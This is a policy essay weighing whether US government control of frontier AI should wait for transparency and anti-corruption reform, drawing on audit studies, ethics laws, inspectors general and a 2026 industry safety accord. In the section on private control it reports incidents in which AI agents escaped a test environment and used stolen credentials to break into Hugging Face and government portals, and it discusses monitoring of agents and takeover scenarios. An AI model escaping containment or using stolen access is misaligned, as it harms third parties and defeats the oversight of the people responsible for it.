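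Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned before work began that their project would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the work should have cost, and compared this with the village's accounts. About 28% of the reported spending was missing where an audit was unlikely, and making an audit certain reduced this by eight percentage points. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, so some seem to have switched to a kind of favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

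Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, having organisers invite them to meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the cost. Workers know when they haven't been paid, but few people can tell how much gravel is under a road. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that villagers' monitoring did work where no audit was coming. Apparently villagers left the job to the auditors when they could. Most misuse of a frontier AI project would be hard to detect, like missing gravel, because outsiders can't easily tell what a cluster of chips has been used for.

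These effects are smaller than the reform-first argument requires. In its simple model, successful reform cuts the chance that officials fail the public from 35% to 15%. If reform cut that chance by the same proportion as the Brazilian audits cut corruption, 8%, it would still be 32%, and the value of a transfer would rise only from 30 to 36. A cut in proportion to Olken's would lower the chance to 25% and raise the value to 50. Reducing theft from road projects is quite different from governing AI honestly, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

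### Informing voters directly

Campaign groups often tell voters directly how their politicians have performed, rather than working through auditors and prosecutors. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven randomised trials of such campaigns in six countries and completed six of the trials. The teams agreed beforehand how they would combine the results, so nobody could later select only the favourable ones. Overall, they found no evidence that typical non-partisan campaigns changed how people voted.

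The trials' results are hard to reconcile with the Brazilian elections, but the two kinds of disclosure differed. The Brazilian audits were official findings that whole towns could hear about on the radio and opponents could use in their campaigns. The trials mostly gave information to individual voters shortly before an election. Dunning and colleagues' exploratory analyses also suggest that campaigns could work better under some conditions. The combined result is still a reason not to rely on voters reading a government website that lists AI contracts.

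### When openness makes officials worse

Vietnam is a one-party state, and the party vets candidates for the National Assembly. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) had an online newspaper publish profiles of randomly chosen delegates, including what they said when questioning ministers. On average, the profiles did not change the delegates' performance. But profiled delegates from provinces with high internet use spoke less afterwards and were less likely to return to the assembly. Malesky and colleagues think these delegates feared embarrassing the regime.

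The harm appears only when the researchers separate delegates by how many of their constituents were online, which is weaker evidence than an average effect would be. Anderson disputes their interpretation in *Sunshine works*, a comment published by the World Bank. The mechanism is still plausible, because more publicity will make an official more cautious towards whoever can end their career. In Vietnam that is the party, and for an American official whom the president can dismiss, it may be the president.

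Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that openness can do harm in a democracy too. He distinguishes between seeing the consequences of an expert's action and seeing the action itself. When experts know that people are watching their actions, those who want to look competent may ignore their own information and do what people expect a competent expert to do.

Suppose 90% of new AI models are safe. Half of the officials who check them are able and always right, while the other half are weak and right 70% of the time, and no official knows which kind they are. If they all follow their checks, able officials block 10% of models and weak ones block 34%, because weak officials raise many false alarms. An observer who sees only the decision will put the chance that the official is able at 23% after a block and 58% after an approval. An official who cares about promotion will therefore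 approve a model despite a warning.

Letting the public see the consequences as well may not solve this. In the example, a model that triggers a warning is still safe 61% of the time, so an official who wants to be proved right will approve it. That is a bad decision if releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden argue more generally that seeing consequences can leave the public worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Frontier AI is an obvious case. An official's reputation should depend on whether the warning justified the decision, so somebody has to read the evidence the official had at the time.

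### Open votes and lobbyists

Congress's *Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970* opened committee business meetings unless a majority voted to close them, and required committees to announce how members voted. It also led the House to make public many individual votes on amendments that would previously have gone unrecorded. *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (D'Angelo and Ranalli, 2019) argues that lobbyists gained most from this. Lobbyists can now check whether a legislator voted as promised, while few citizens follow votes on amendments.

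The secret ballot protects voters because nobody pays much for a vote they can't verify. In the capture model, an open vote makes a corrupt bargain easier to enforce. *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy*, co-written by David King, points out that the framers of the US Constitution negotiated behind closed shutters.

The historical evidence that open votes help lobbyists is weaker than the logic behind the claim. Lobbying grew after 1970, but so did federal regulation, which gave companies more reason to lobby. Secret votes would also stop voters from checking whether their representatives kept their promises. Brookings' *Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong* (2016) answers a related claim, that privacy helps legislators compromise. A congressional committee on the deficit negotiated in private in 2011 and still failed, because its members disagreed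 about taxes. That failure is evidence against using secrecy to end deadlock, but it has little bearing on whether open votes help lobbyists.

Much of the disagreement over transparency disappears once the timing of disclosure is clear. The American Interest's *The Limits of Transparency* (2015) distinguishes openness before, during and after a decision, and suggests that demands to watch decisions being made mostly serve reporters and pressure groups. Audits, test results and written reasons published after a decision can be defended reasonably well against the objections above. So can disclosure of who paid or met an official, because it shows voters who is lobbying. In the theoretical model in *The Case for Lobbying Transparency* (Zerbini, 2026), this kind of disclosure helps voters control interest groups, and groups that already have access prefer to avoid it. Live broadcasts of an AI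 safety board's deliberations would be much harder to defend.

### Share trading by American officials

The best-known American reform proposal is a ban on share trading by members of Congress. Members may currently trade individual shares if they disclose each trade within 45 days. In July 2026 the House voted 232–198 to stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying shares. The bill would have let them keep shares they already owned and sell them with a week's notice, according to AP's *House votes to limit stock trading by members of Congress* (2026). It left out the president and included an unrelated requirement for voters to show identification. The bill was blocked in the Senate on 30 September, when it got 53 of the 60 votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades*.

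House Republicans tried again in December with a bill to restrict stock trading by members of Congress. It would fine offenders at least $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was greater, and take any gains. Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, notes that a stricter bipartisan bill, which would make members sell their shares, was introduced in September 2025 but never got a committee hearing. Some Republicans joined Democrats in calling the new bill too weak. On 4 December its sponsors produced a version that also covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. WSOC-TV's *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, Supreme Court* reports that a House vote is expected the following week.

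Including the president in a stock-trading ban matters most for frontier AI, because the president would have more control over a government project than any legislator. The Pulse of NH's *House passes bill that would ban members from buying stock* reported that Trump's investment advisers made more than 21,000 trades on his behalf in 2025, many in companies his administration regulates or deals with. Democrats have promised a ban in January but disagree about whether to cover the president, who would have to sign it, according to Zeteo's *Will Democrats Exempt Trump From a Stock-Trading Ban*. They could ban trading by House members immediately through a House rule, but the rule wouldn't have the force of law.

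### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are auditors and investigators who work inside federal agencies but are supposed to be independent of them. They are the closest American equivalent to Brazil's auditors. After Trump dismissed several in his first term, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring presidents to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen without giving either, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records.

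That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued. Spector reported for Reuters that the judge saw no irreparable harm and noted that Trump could lawfully remove them again after 30 days' notice. The 2022 law therefore made the president's breach easy to prove but gave the inspectors little protection.

The remaining offices have fewer staff and produce fewer reports. The average office in a cabinet department had lost more than 19% of its staff since December 2024, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, citing the same organisation, reported 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 financial year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. These counts don't measure quality, but eleven current and former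 staff told NOTUS that some inspectors had boosted the president and his appointees.

Officials can weaken an inspector general without dismissing anyone. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* reported that Bill Pulte, the director of the housing finance regulator, moved to cut its inspector general's budget by more than 60% after the inspector general's office took part in an investigation of him. The office's staff told Congress they would have to stop essentially all criminal investigations.

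Inspectors general also have failings. According to a July 2026 letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), Congress's auditors examined the council that investigates misconduct by inspectors general and found that some of its final reports didn't reflect the conclusions of the office that investigated. The committee is considering whether to take these investigations away from the council.

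Giving an AI regulator more independence may also have become harder. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes further cases that could weaken protection for ordinary civil servants. Reformers who want a watchdog that the president can't dismiss may have to put it under Congress, as the Government Accountability Office is.

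### Foreign agents, political money and business interests

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and disclose that work. The Justice Department's inspector general counted only seven criminal cases under the act between 1966 and 2015. Enforcement picked up after the 2016 election, but in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which excludes most of the lobbying the law was meant to expose.

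Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. A bill to close this gap, the DISCLOSE Act, failed in the Senate in 2010 and has failed there again since. In May 2025 the Federal Election Commission lost the quorum it needs to open investigations or impose fines, so it could not enforce even the existing disclosure rules as spending on the midterms began.

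The main criminal law on conflicts of interest bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice president. They must disclose their holdings but do not have to sell them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the ethics pledge that President Biden had required of appointees, which included limits on lobbying after they left government.

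Hiding who owns a company also became easier. A 2021 law required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies. The register was never public, so voters couldn't have used it to learn who had bought into World Liberty Financial, though it could have helped investigators in similar cases.

### How long reform takes

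Brazil's audits affected an election within two years because the executive could start them without waiting for a new law. American reforms that needed legislation have taken longer, and officials have undone or ignored several of them quickly:

| Reform | Time to become law | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of share trades by members of Congress | Six years, 2006 to 2012 | In 2013 Congress dropped plans for a searchable online database and for posting most staff disclosures |
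| Reporting of companies' real owners | About 13 years, 2008 to 2021 | The Treasury exempted domestic companies in 2025 |
| Notice and reasons for dismissing inspectors general | About two years, 2020 to 2022 | The president ignored the law in January 2025 |
| Naming the donors behind political nonprofits | Not passed since 2010 | |

The table covers reforms that people still argue about, so it may make reform look slower and more fragile than it usually is. The Inspector General Act of 1978, for example, has lasted almost half a century. But the table suggests that passing a law is a poor test of whether reform has happened. A better test is whether the law has worked for some time, preferably against someone powerful.

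The political conditions for reform are unusually good. More than half of midterm voters told the AP Voter Poll that government corruption was crucial to their vote for Congress, a larger share than said the same about the cost of living. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and is unlikely to sign one that restricts his own trading.

### Conditions that outsiders could check

"Transparent and not corrupt" is too vague to serve as a condition for government control, because supporters could declare it met at any time and opponents could say that it never would be. The evidence above suggests some narrower conditions:

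| Condition | How to check it | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody who can decide on frontier models, including the president, owns shares in AI developers or their suppliers | Financial disclosures and proof of sale | Not met |
| A lottery picks senior officials and AI contracts for audit every year | Records of the draw and publication dates | No such lottery |
| Inspectors covering AI have secure budgets, and presidents obey the law on dismissing them | Budgets and notices to Congress | Not met |
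| Officials publish their meetings with developers and foreign governments within 30 days | Comparison with companies' and visitors' records | Partly met: lobbyists' quarterly reports don't list individual meetings |
| Officials record their reasons before they restrict a model or developer, and a court or congressional committee can read them | Dated documents | Not met when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |

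Officials could meet some of these conditions on paper while keeping inspectors away from anything important. It would help to also require that an inspector has published a finding against a senior official and still has their job and budget a year later. A government with no misconduct to find would struggle to meet that condition, so investigators could also test the system by submitting a fake complaint or planting an irregular contract to see whether anyone follows up.

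Other parts of the standard require judgement. No audit can determine how much corruption is tolerable, since that depends on how bad private control is. People who agree with Lessig will call a government corrupt as long as candidates depend on rich donors, even if it meets every condition in the table. An official who sides with a developer may have been captured or may be right. People must also judge how long a government has to meet the conditions before anyone should expect it to keep meeting them after the next election.

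Someone also has to certify that the conditions are met, and the administration that would gain control has an obvious conflict of interest. The Government Accountability Office is probably the best existing candidate, because its head serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. But it would need staff who understand frontier models and are allowed to see secret programmes, and officials have often resisted giving it access to intelligence work.

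## The case against waiting for reform

Anyone who insists on transparency and anti-corruption reform first is choosing to leave frontier AI with private companies, probably for years. Critics of this position doubt that the companies deserve to keep control for that long.

### Private control has the same faults

Companies can hide things too, and OpenAI's critics could point to several events in 2026. In July a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI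 employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally, was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In a public letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers maintained that they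 had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts.

OpenAI's research leaders replied, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They didn't describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

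Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds troublesome. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outside commentators believed the researchers, largely because of how OpenAI had treated earlier dissenters. That is a reasonable starting point for people who haven't seen the policy or the evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. The researchers also asked OpenAI to clearly explain how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's response to that request will be a better guide to its intentions than its statement.

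California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their own managers, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people they can safely report to.

Other incidents suggest that OpenAI was slow to find or admit its failures. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of two American federal agencies without OpenAI noticing. According to the New York Times, employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its new models properly during tests,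 and the managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

A defender of the reform-first argument can accept all of this and still point out that the public learned much of it within months. Outside researchers, reporters and a foreign prime minister exposed parts of it. The three researchers could post their complaint online, but someone on a classified government project could go to prison for a complaint that revealed secret details. A government could also have classified the break-ins. OpenAI's record is a good reason to value private control less, but it doesn't make officials more trustworthy.

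### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It describes four layers of checks for each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, and prevent it from hacking other systems
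- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Thayer, of the Trump-aligned think tank, wrote in Townhall that each developer had agreed under the accord to embed outside evaluators inside its laboratories. Under the published text, companies only "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, who could visit once a year. Amodei and Altman had made separate, earlier promises to embed evaluators, as Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* makes clear.

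The other disagreement is about enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the text contains none. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies for the Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike out both words. The companies do promise that they "will" meet regularly, and in the closing lines they use firmer language, describing themselves as "committed" to the controls and audits. But no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company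 that skips the audits.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. The accord did mark a change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators because of their ideological leanings, as *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still decide how much oversight they get.

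Critics of private control can fairly cite the accord as proof that companies will go on policing themselves. But the president also signed it, and his administration chose not to ask for the audit reports. An administration that doesn't want to read a private company's safety audit seems unlikely to supervise the company closely as its owner. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, which would correct the accord's main weakness without transferring ownership.

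### How much time there may be

A second objection is that powerful AI will arrive before reform does. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

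METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours.

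American reform is much slower. The law on notice for dismissing inspectors general took about two years to pass. In two years at METR's rate, time horizons would double nearly seven times, growing a hundredfold to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The law on disclosing share trades took six years to pass, and extrapolating that far gives numbers too large to be meaningful.

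Such forecasts deserve some caution. Before the November update, even the AI Futures author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would replace top researchers before 2029, and the group could change its forecasts again. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, many with answers a computer can check, and a trend this steep can't continue forever.

Other well-informed people expect more time. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, thinks AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities is two to three years away, The Free Press Journal reported in October. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. Progress since then has been faster than most sceptics expected, but the paper's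 argument is about adoption, which METR doesn't measure. The argument is less reassuring about accidents, which can happen before AI is widely adopted, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers.

Hassabis's estimate leaves time for narrow reforms, such as logs of government AI use, but barely any for campaign finance reform, while Narayanan and Kapoor's leaves time for both. The risk of waiting depends on how dangerous AI is as well as on the timeline. In the earlier model, waiting stopped being worthwhile once the cumulative chance of a disaster passed 13%, which would take just under three years at a steady 5% a year.

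Reform-first advocates can reasonably reply that, if the AI Futures Project is right, the officials who would control the most powerful AI ever built are the ones in office now, and voters can't replace the president before January 2029. Short timelines make delay more dangerous, but they also make it more important who takes control. The objection also assumes that government control would prevent the disaster. A government can take over an industry quickly, as Wilson did when he seized the railways on two days' notice, but it can't learn to test frontier models that fast. For the first year or two after a takeover, the same engineers would probably run the same tests as before.

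### Accidents, misuse and political power

Some people who worry about AI want government control because it would leave fewer developers. Each independent developer adds to the chance that someone will make a serious mistake or that a reckless or malicious person will get hold of a dangerous system. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both wanted few countries to have them. The United States and China might come to want the same for the most capable AI.

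Arithmetic supports the point about accidents. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. A single project would be safer than all five together unless it were almost five times as dangerous as each developer.

But the companies' risks aren't independent. They use similar methods and hire from one another, so they may share a flaw that none of them notices. Closing four of them would then reduce the danger much less. A single project in a race with China might also be considerably more reckless than a company that fears lawsuits. An American takeover would cover only American developers. Chinese and freely available models are a few months behind, as Schneier and Sanders point out, so American control would bring only a short delay unless China agreed to limits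 too. A licensing law could also reduce the number of developers without making the government the owner.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises a different problem. If one project's AI improved fast enough to give the project a decisive advantage over everyone else, the project would in effect govern the world, and nobody designed or tested corporate governance for that. A company's AI would by default follow its chief executive or its board. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even a board that kept control would answer to the largest shareholders.

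The September accord leaves its final layer of oversight to boards like OpenAI's, which can be weak. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Libertarians reply that corporate power rarely lasts. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recalls that serious people once thought Facebook's dominance would be permanent unless Washington stepped in, but then teenagers left for other sites. This is a fair warning against predicting permanent dominance, but users could leave Facebook because alternatives existed. In Forethought's scenario, the leading project could stop anyone else from building an alternative.

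Forethought's argument is also narrower than a case for American nationalisation. Forethought considers only the possibility that the first project becomes a world government, and explicitly does not claim that government leadership is best overall. It favours a coalition of democracies over a single country, so that if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. The arrangement would be temporary, with an agreed date for renegotiation.

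Forethought expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without other countries, so waiting might only lead to a worse takeover. It also argues that most of the benefit of shared power comes early. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a far bigger step than going from there to the whole world, so a good arrangement now could be better than a perfect one later. However, this counts people as represented if they live in a democracy. People who want reform first question whether American voters really control their government, and if they don't, the first step brings much less representation than Forethought assumes.

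### Preconditions that keep growing

Demanding reform first can also become a way of never agreeing to government control. Companies that want to stay private have an interest in finding one more reform for the government to complete. Development experts argued about a similar problem in the 2000s, when some wanted poor or unstable countries to build courts and competent agencies before holding elections.

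In *The "Sequencing" Fallacy* (2007), Thomas Carothers, an American expert on democracy aid, attacked the advice to build strong institutions before holding elections. He argued that autocrats will seldom build strong courts because they benefit from weak ones, and that postponing elections removes one of the few pressures on them to try. In his view, well-meaning outsiders who recommend waiting end up giving autocrats an excuse to delay elections. Carothers accepted that institutions matter, but wanted countries to build them while moving gradually towards elections.

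Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder replied in the same journal that year. Their research had found that countries starting to democratise with weak institutions were more likely to go to war. They worried that elections held too early can produce violence and nationalist politics that make a later attempt at democracy harder, but they denied wanting to postpone democracy indefinitely.

In the debate over frontier AI, Carothers's point about incentives applies to any official who would have to pass reforms that limit their own power. Mansfield and Snyder's point about lasting damage applies if control of frontier AI would help a bad government entrench itself. The reform-first case is stronger for AI in one respect, because an autocrat who is supposed to reform stays in power while elections are postponed, whereas officials would not get control of AI until they reformed. If they want that control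 badly enough, requiring reform first gives them a reason to change.

The European Union has tried this on a large scale by requiring countries that wanted to join to strengthen their courts and democratic institutions. Many did so because membership was valuable, but the results after they joined were mixed. Hungary joined in 2004, and from 2010 its government weakened the courts and brought much of the media under friendly ownership. The EU found it much harder to discipline a member than to refuse an applicant. It admitted Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 although it considered their anti-corruption reforms unfinished, and then monitored them until 2023.

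Preconditions therefore seem to work best when the reward is large and someone else can withhold it. The EU could reject an applicant. Only Congress and the courts might have similar power over an American president who wants control of an AI developer, and reformers want to make both more independent.

In *Good Enough Governance* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Merilee Grindle proposed that reformers ask which few conditions are necessary for a particular goal and leave the rest for later. She noted that the World Bank's 1997 *World Development Report* mentioned 45 aspects of good governance that poor countries should attend to, and that by 2002 the number had reached 116. No government could do all of that at once, and rich countries had developed without much of it.

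For frontier AI, a reform would belong on the list only if government control would do more harm than good without it. Inspectors whom the president can't easily remove would probably qualify, since nobody could detect other failures without them. A complete overhaul of campaign finance probably wouldn't, unless Lessig is right that Congress can't serve the public until it happens. Reformers would also have to settle the list and name who certifies the reforms before anyone proposed a takeover, so that neither side could change the standard afterwards. These rules answer most of the objection, but they don't help with people who would reject government control on any terms and want the list only to delay it.

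### If governments take control anyway

The last objection is that waiting may not be an option. Industry leaders were openly discussing nationalisation by March 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, warned that nationalisation would follow if Silicon Valley took people's office jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. Altman said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project, though he didn't think this very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

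The government has also been taking partial control without waiting for reform. It restricted Anthropic's models in June, and in August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the government takes control in small steps like these, a rule requiring reform before nationalisation may never apply.

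Proposals for full public ownership come mainly from the left. Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, national laboratories would develop OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres under strict rules on what they could charge. Researchers would earn civil-service pay and could leave if they wanted more. The plan depends on investors abandoning the two companies, which Anthropic's flotation suggests they are far from doing.

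Ackerman would act immediately. In his October column, he attacks Anthropic for its view of when regulators should block a model, which he reads as tolerating up to 50 people killed or seriously injured. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied that he wanted expropriation. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) offers the owners $20 and bus fare in its subtitle. He also describes the industry as embedding itself within the "Security State". But the agencies he distrusts belong to the government that would confiscate the companies, so confiscation could bring AI closer to those agencies unless the law kept them from controlling it.

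Schneier and Sanders write that democratic oversight could make the models open, transparent and responsive to the public, and that Congress could supervise them more rigorously than venture capitalists have. Venture capitalists set a low standard, which even a flawed Congress might meet. Congress also has long experience funding research, with a portfolio of about $200 billion, but most of that research doesn't give the president a tool for surveillance or persuasion. Schneier and Sanders list nuclear power among the successes, but the Atomic Energy Commission hid its worst accident estimate, and the congressional committee with full access mostly urged it to expand faster.

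So their plan does assume much of what reform-first advocates doubt. Its structure is more useful than its reliance on Congress. Local ownership of the data centres would make it harder for one administration to control everything, at least if the utilities could refuse a federal order. But the laboratories would still decide how the models behaved, and the president could presumably replace the laboratories' leaders unless Congress protected them from removal and the courts upheld that protection.

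People can believe a takeover is likely without supporting it. Campaigners can oppose government control before reform and still draft the terms on which it should happen, much as people who oppose a war can support the laws of war. A ready-made plan could make a takeover easier, and officials could adopt its powers but drop its safeguards. Reformers can reduce that risk by starting with measures that would help under private or government ownership, such as legally protecting employees who talk to outside evaluators and publishing the government's review framework. The administration could publish the framework immediately without a new law.

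## How different arrangements for controlling frontier AI compare

Anyone drafting the terms of a takeover in advance has to decide what kind of control the government should get. The table rates five arrangements on how exposed they are to covert influence and capture, how well the public can hold the people in charge to account, and how easily a later government could undo them. The ratings are rough and based on American institutions as of December 2026.

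| Arrangement | Exposure to covert influence | Exposure to capture | Accountability to the public | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development under regulation | Medium | High | Fairly weak | Easy, unless one company pulls far ahead |
| Minority public stake | Medium to high | High | Weak without votes, better with published votes | Easy on paper, harder in practice |
| Public laboratory beside private ones | Low to medium | Low to medium | Good if the work is open | Easy |
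| Single national project | High | High | Weak | Hard |
| Multinational project | Medium | Medium | Weak for any one country's voters | Fairly hard |

The four tests don't measure how much of frontier AI each arrangement lets a government control. A public laboratory does well on them partly because it would leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to release what they like.

### Private development under regulation

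When several private companies control frontier AI, secret leverage over one chief executive doesn't give someone influence over the other companies. But company leaders mostly don't go through the vetting required for security clearances, so the risk of secret influence is medium. Regulatory capture is the bigger weakness, because regulators depend on the companies for information and expertise. Voters can't dismiss a chief executive, although courts, journalists and rival companies expose some failures.

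Regulation is easy to reverse, for better or worse. The reporting duties that Biden imposed on developers by executive order in 2023 ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had hoped to build on such duties. Developers who already had to report large training runs would later have to assess the risks as well, and perhaps get approval, while reports on data centres would be followed by inspections. Companies that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which would give a regulator strong leverage without the government owning the companies.

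Who chooses the auditors also matters a lot. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office includes independent verification organisations and safety frameworks for frontier developers. Verifiers would be more independent if the government assigned them, as it would under the bill from Representatives Beyer and Jacobs.

### Public stakes and who votes the shares

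A stake adds officials to the list of people worth influencing, and it gives the government a financial reason to go easy on the company. How much the public gets in return depends on the terms, which differ greatly between the main proposals:

| | Kalash's proposal | OpenAI's idea | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Capped or suspended | Not settled | Full votes on half of every class of shares |
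| Board seats | None, or independent trustees with a narrow financial brief | Not settled | As many as the shares allow |
| Manager | A fund separate from ministries that regulate, buy or use AI | A government vehicle modelled on Alaska's oil fund | A seven-member commission within the Treasury |

Kalash wants the public to share the profits while politicians stay out of the business. The government would have no special power over model outputs, and safety rules would come from general laws that independent regulators enforce. In return for public support, the government could negotiate other rights, such as having a third party hold a company's safety documents in case the company fails. This design limits political abuse well but adds almost nothing to the government's ability to stop a dangerous release.

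OpenAI's idea is much less complete. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's policy paper left the design to policymakers and AI companies. Quartz (2026) reports that pooling 5% stakes from the leading developers might need an act of Congress. Alaska's fund is a good model for distributing money, but it doesn't control where oil companies drill. An AI fund that copied it closely would pay citizens dividends without changing who controls the technology.

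Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes furthest. A company would issue new shares until the public held half of every class, including any with extra votes, and later share issues couldn't dilute that half. With half the votes, the public could block any shareholder decision that needs a majority, but couldn't pass one on its own. The commission would put directors on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Those directors could put these goals ahead of profit without fear of being sued, which removes the main obstacle a government director faces under company law.

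The bill has sensible rules against corruption. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after leaving. They would publish their votes every quarter. But their annual report on what public directors did would leave out confidential information that could move the share price, which would often include failed safety tests.

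The commission's independence is doubtful. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who often belong to the president's party. No more than four of the seven members could belong to one party, but the same two leaders would still pick the candidates for the other seats. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, so this one would probably fail too.

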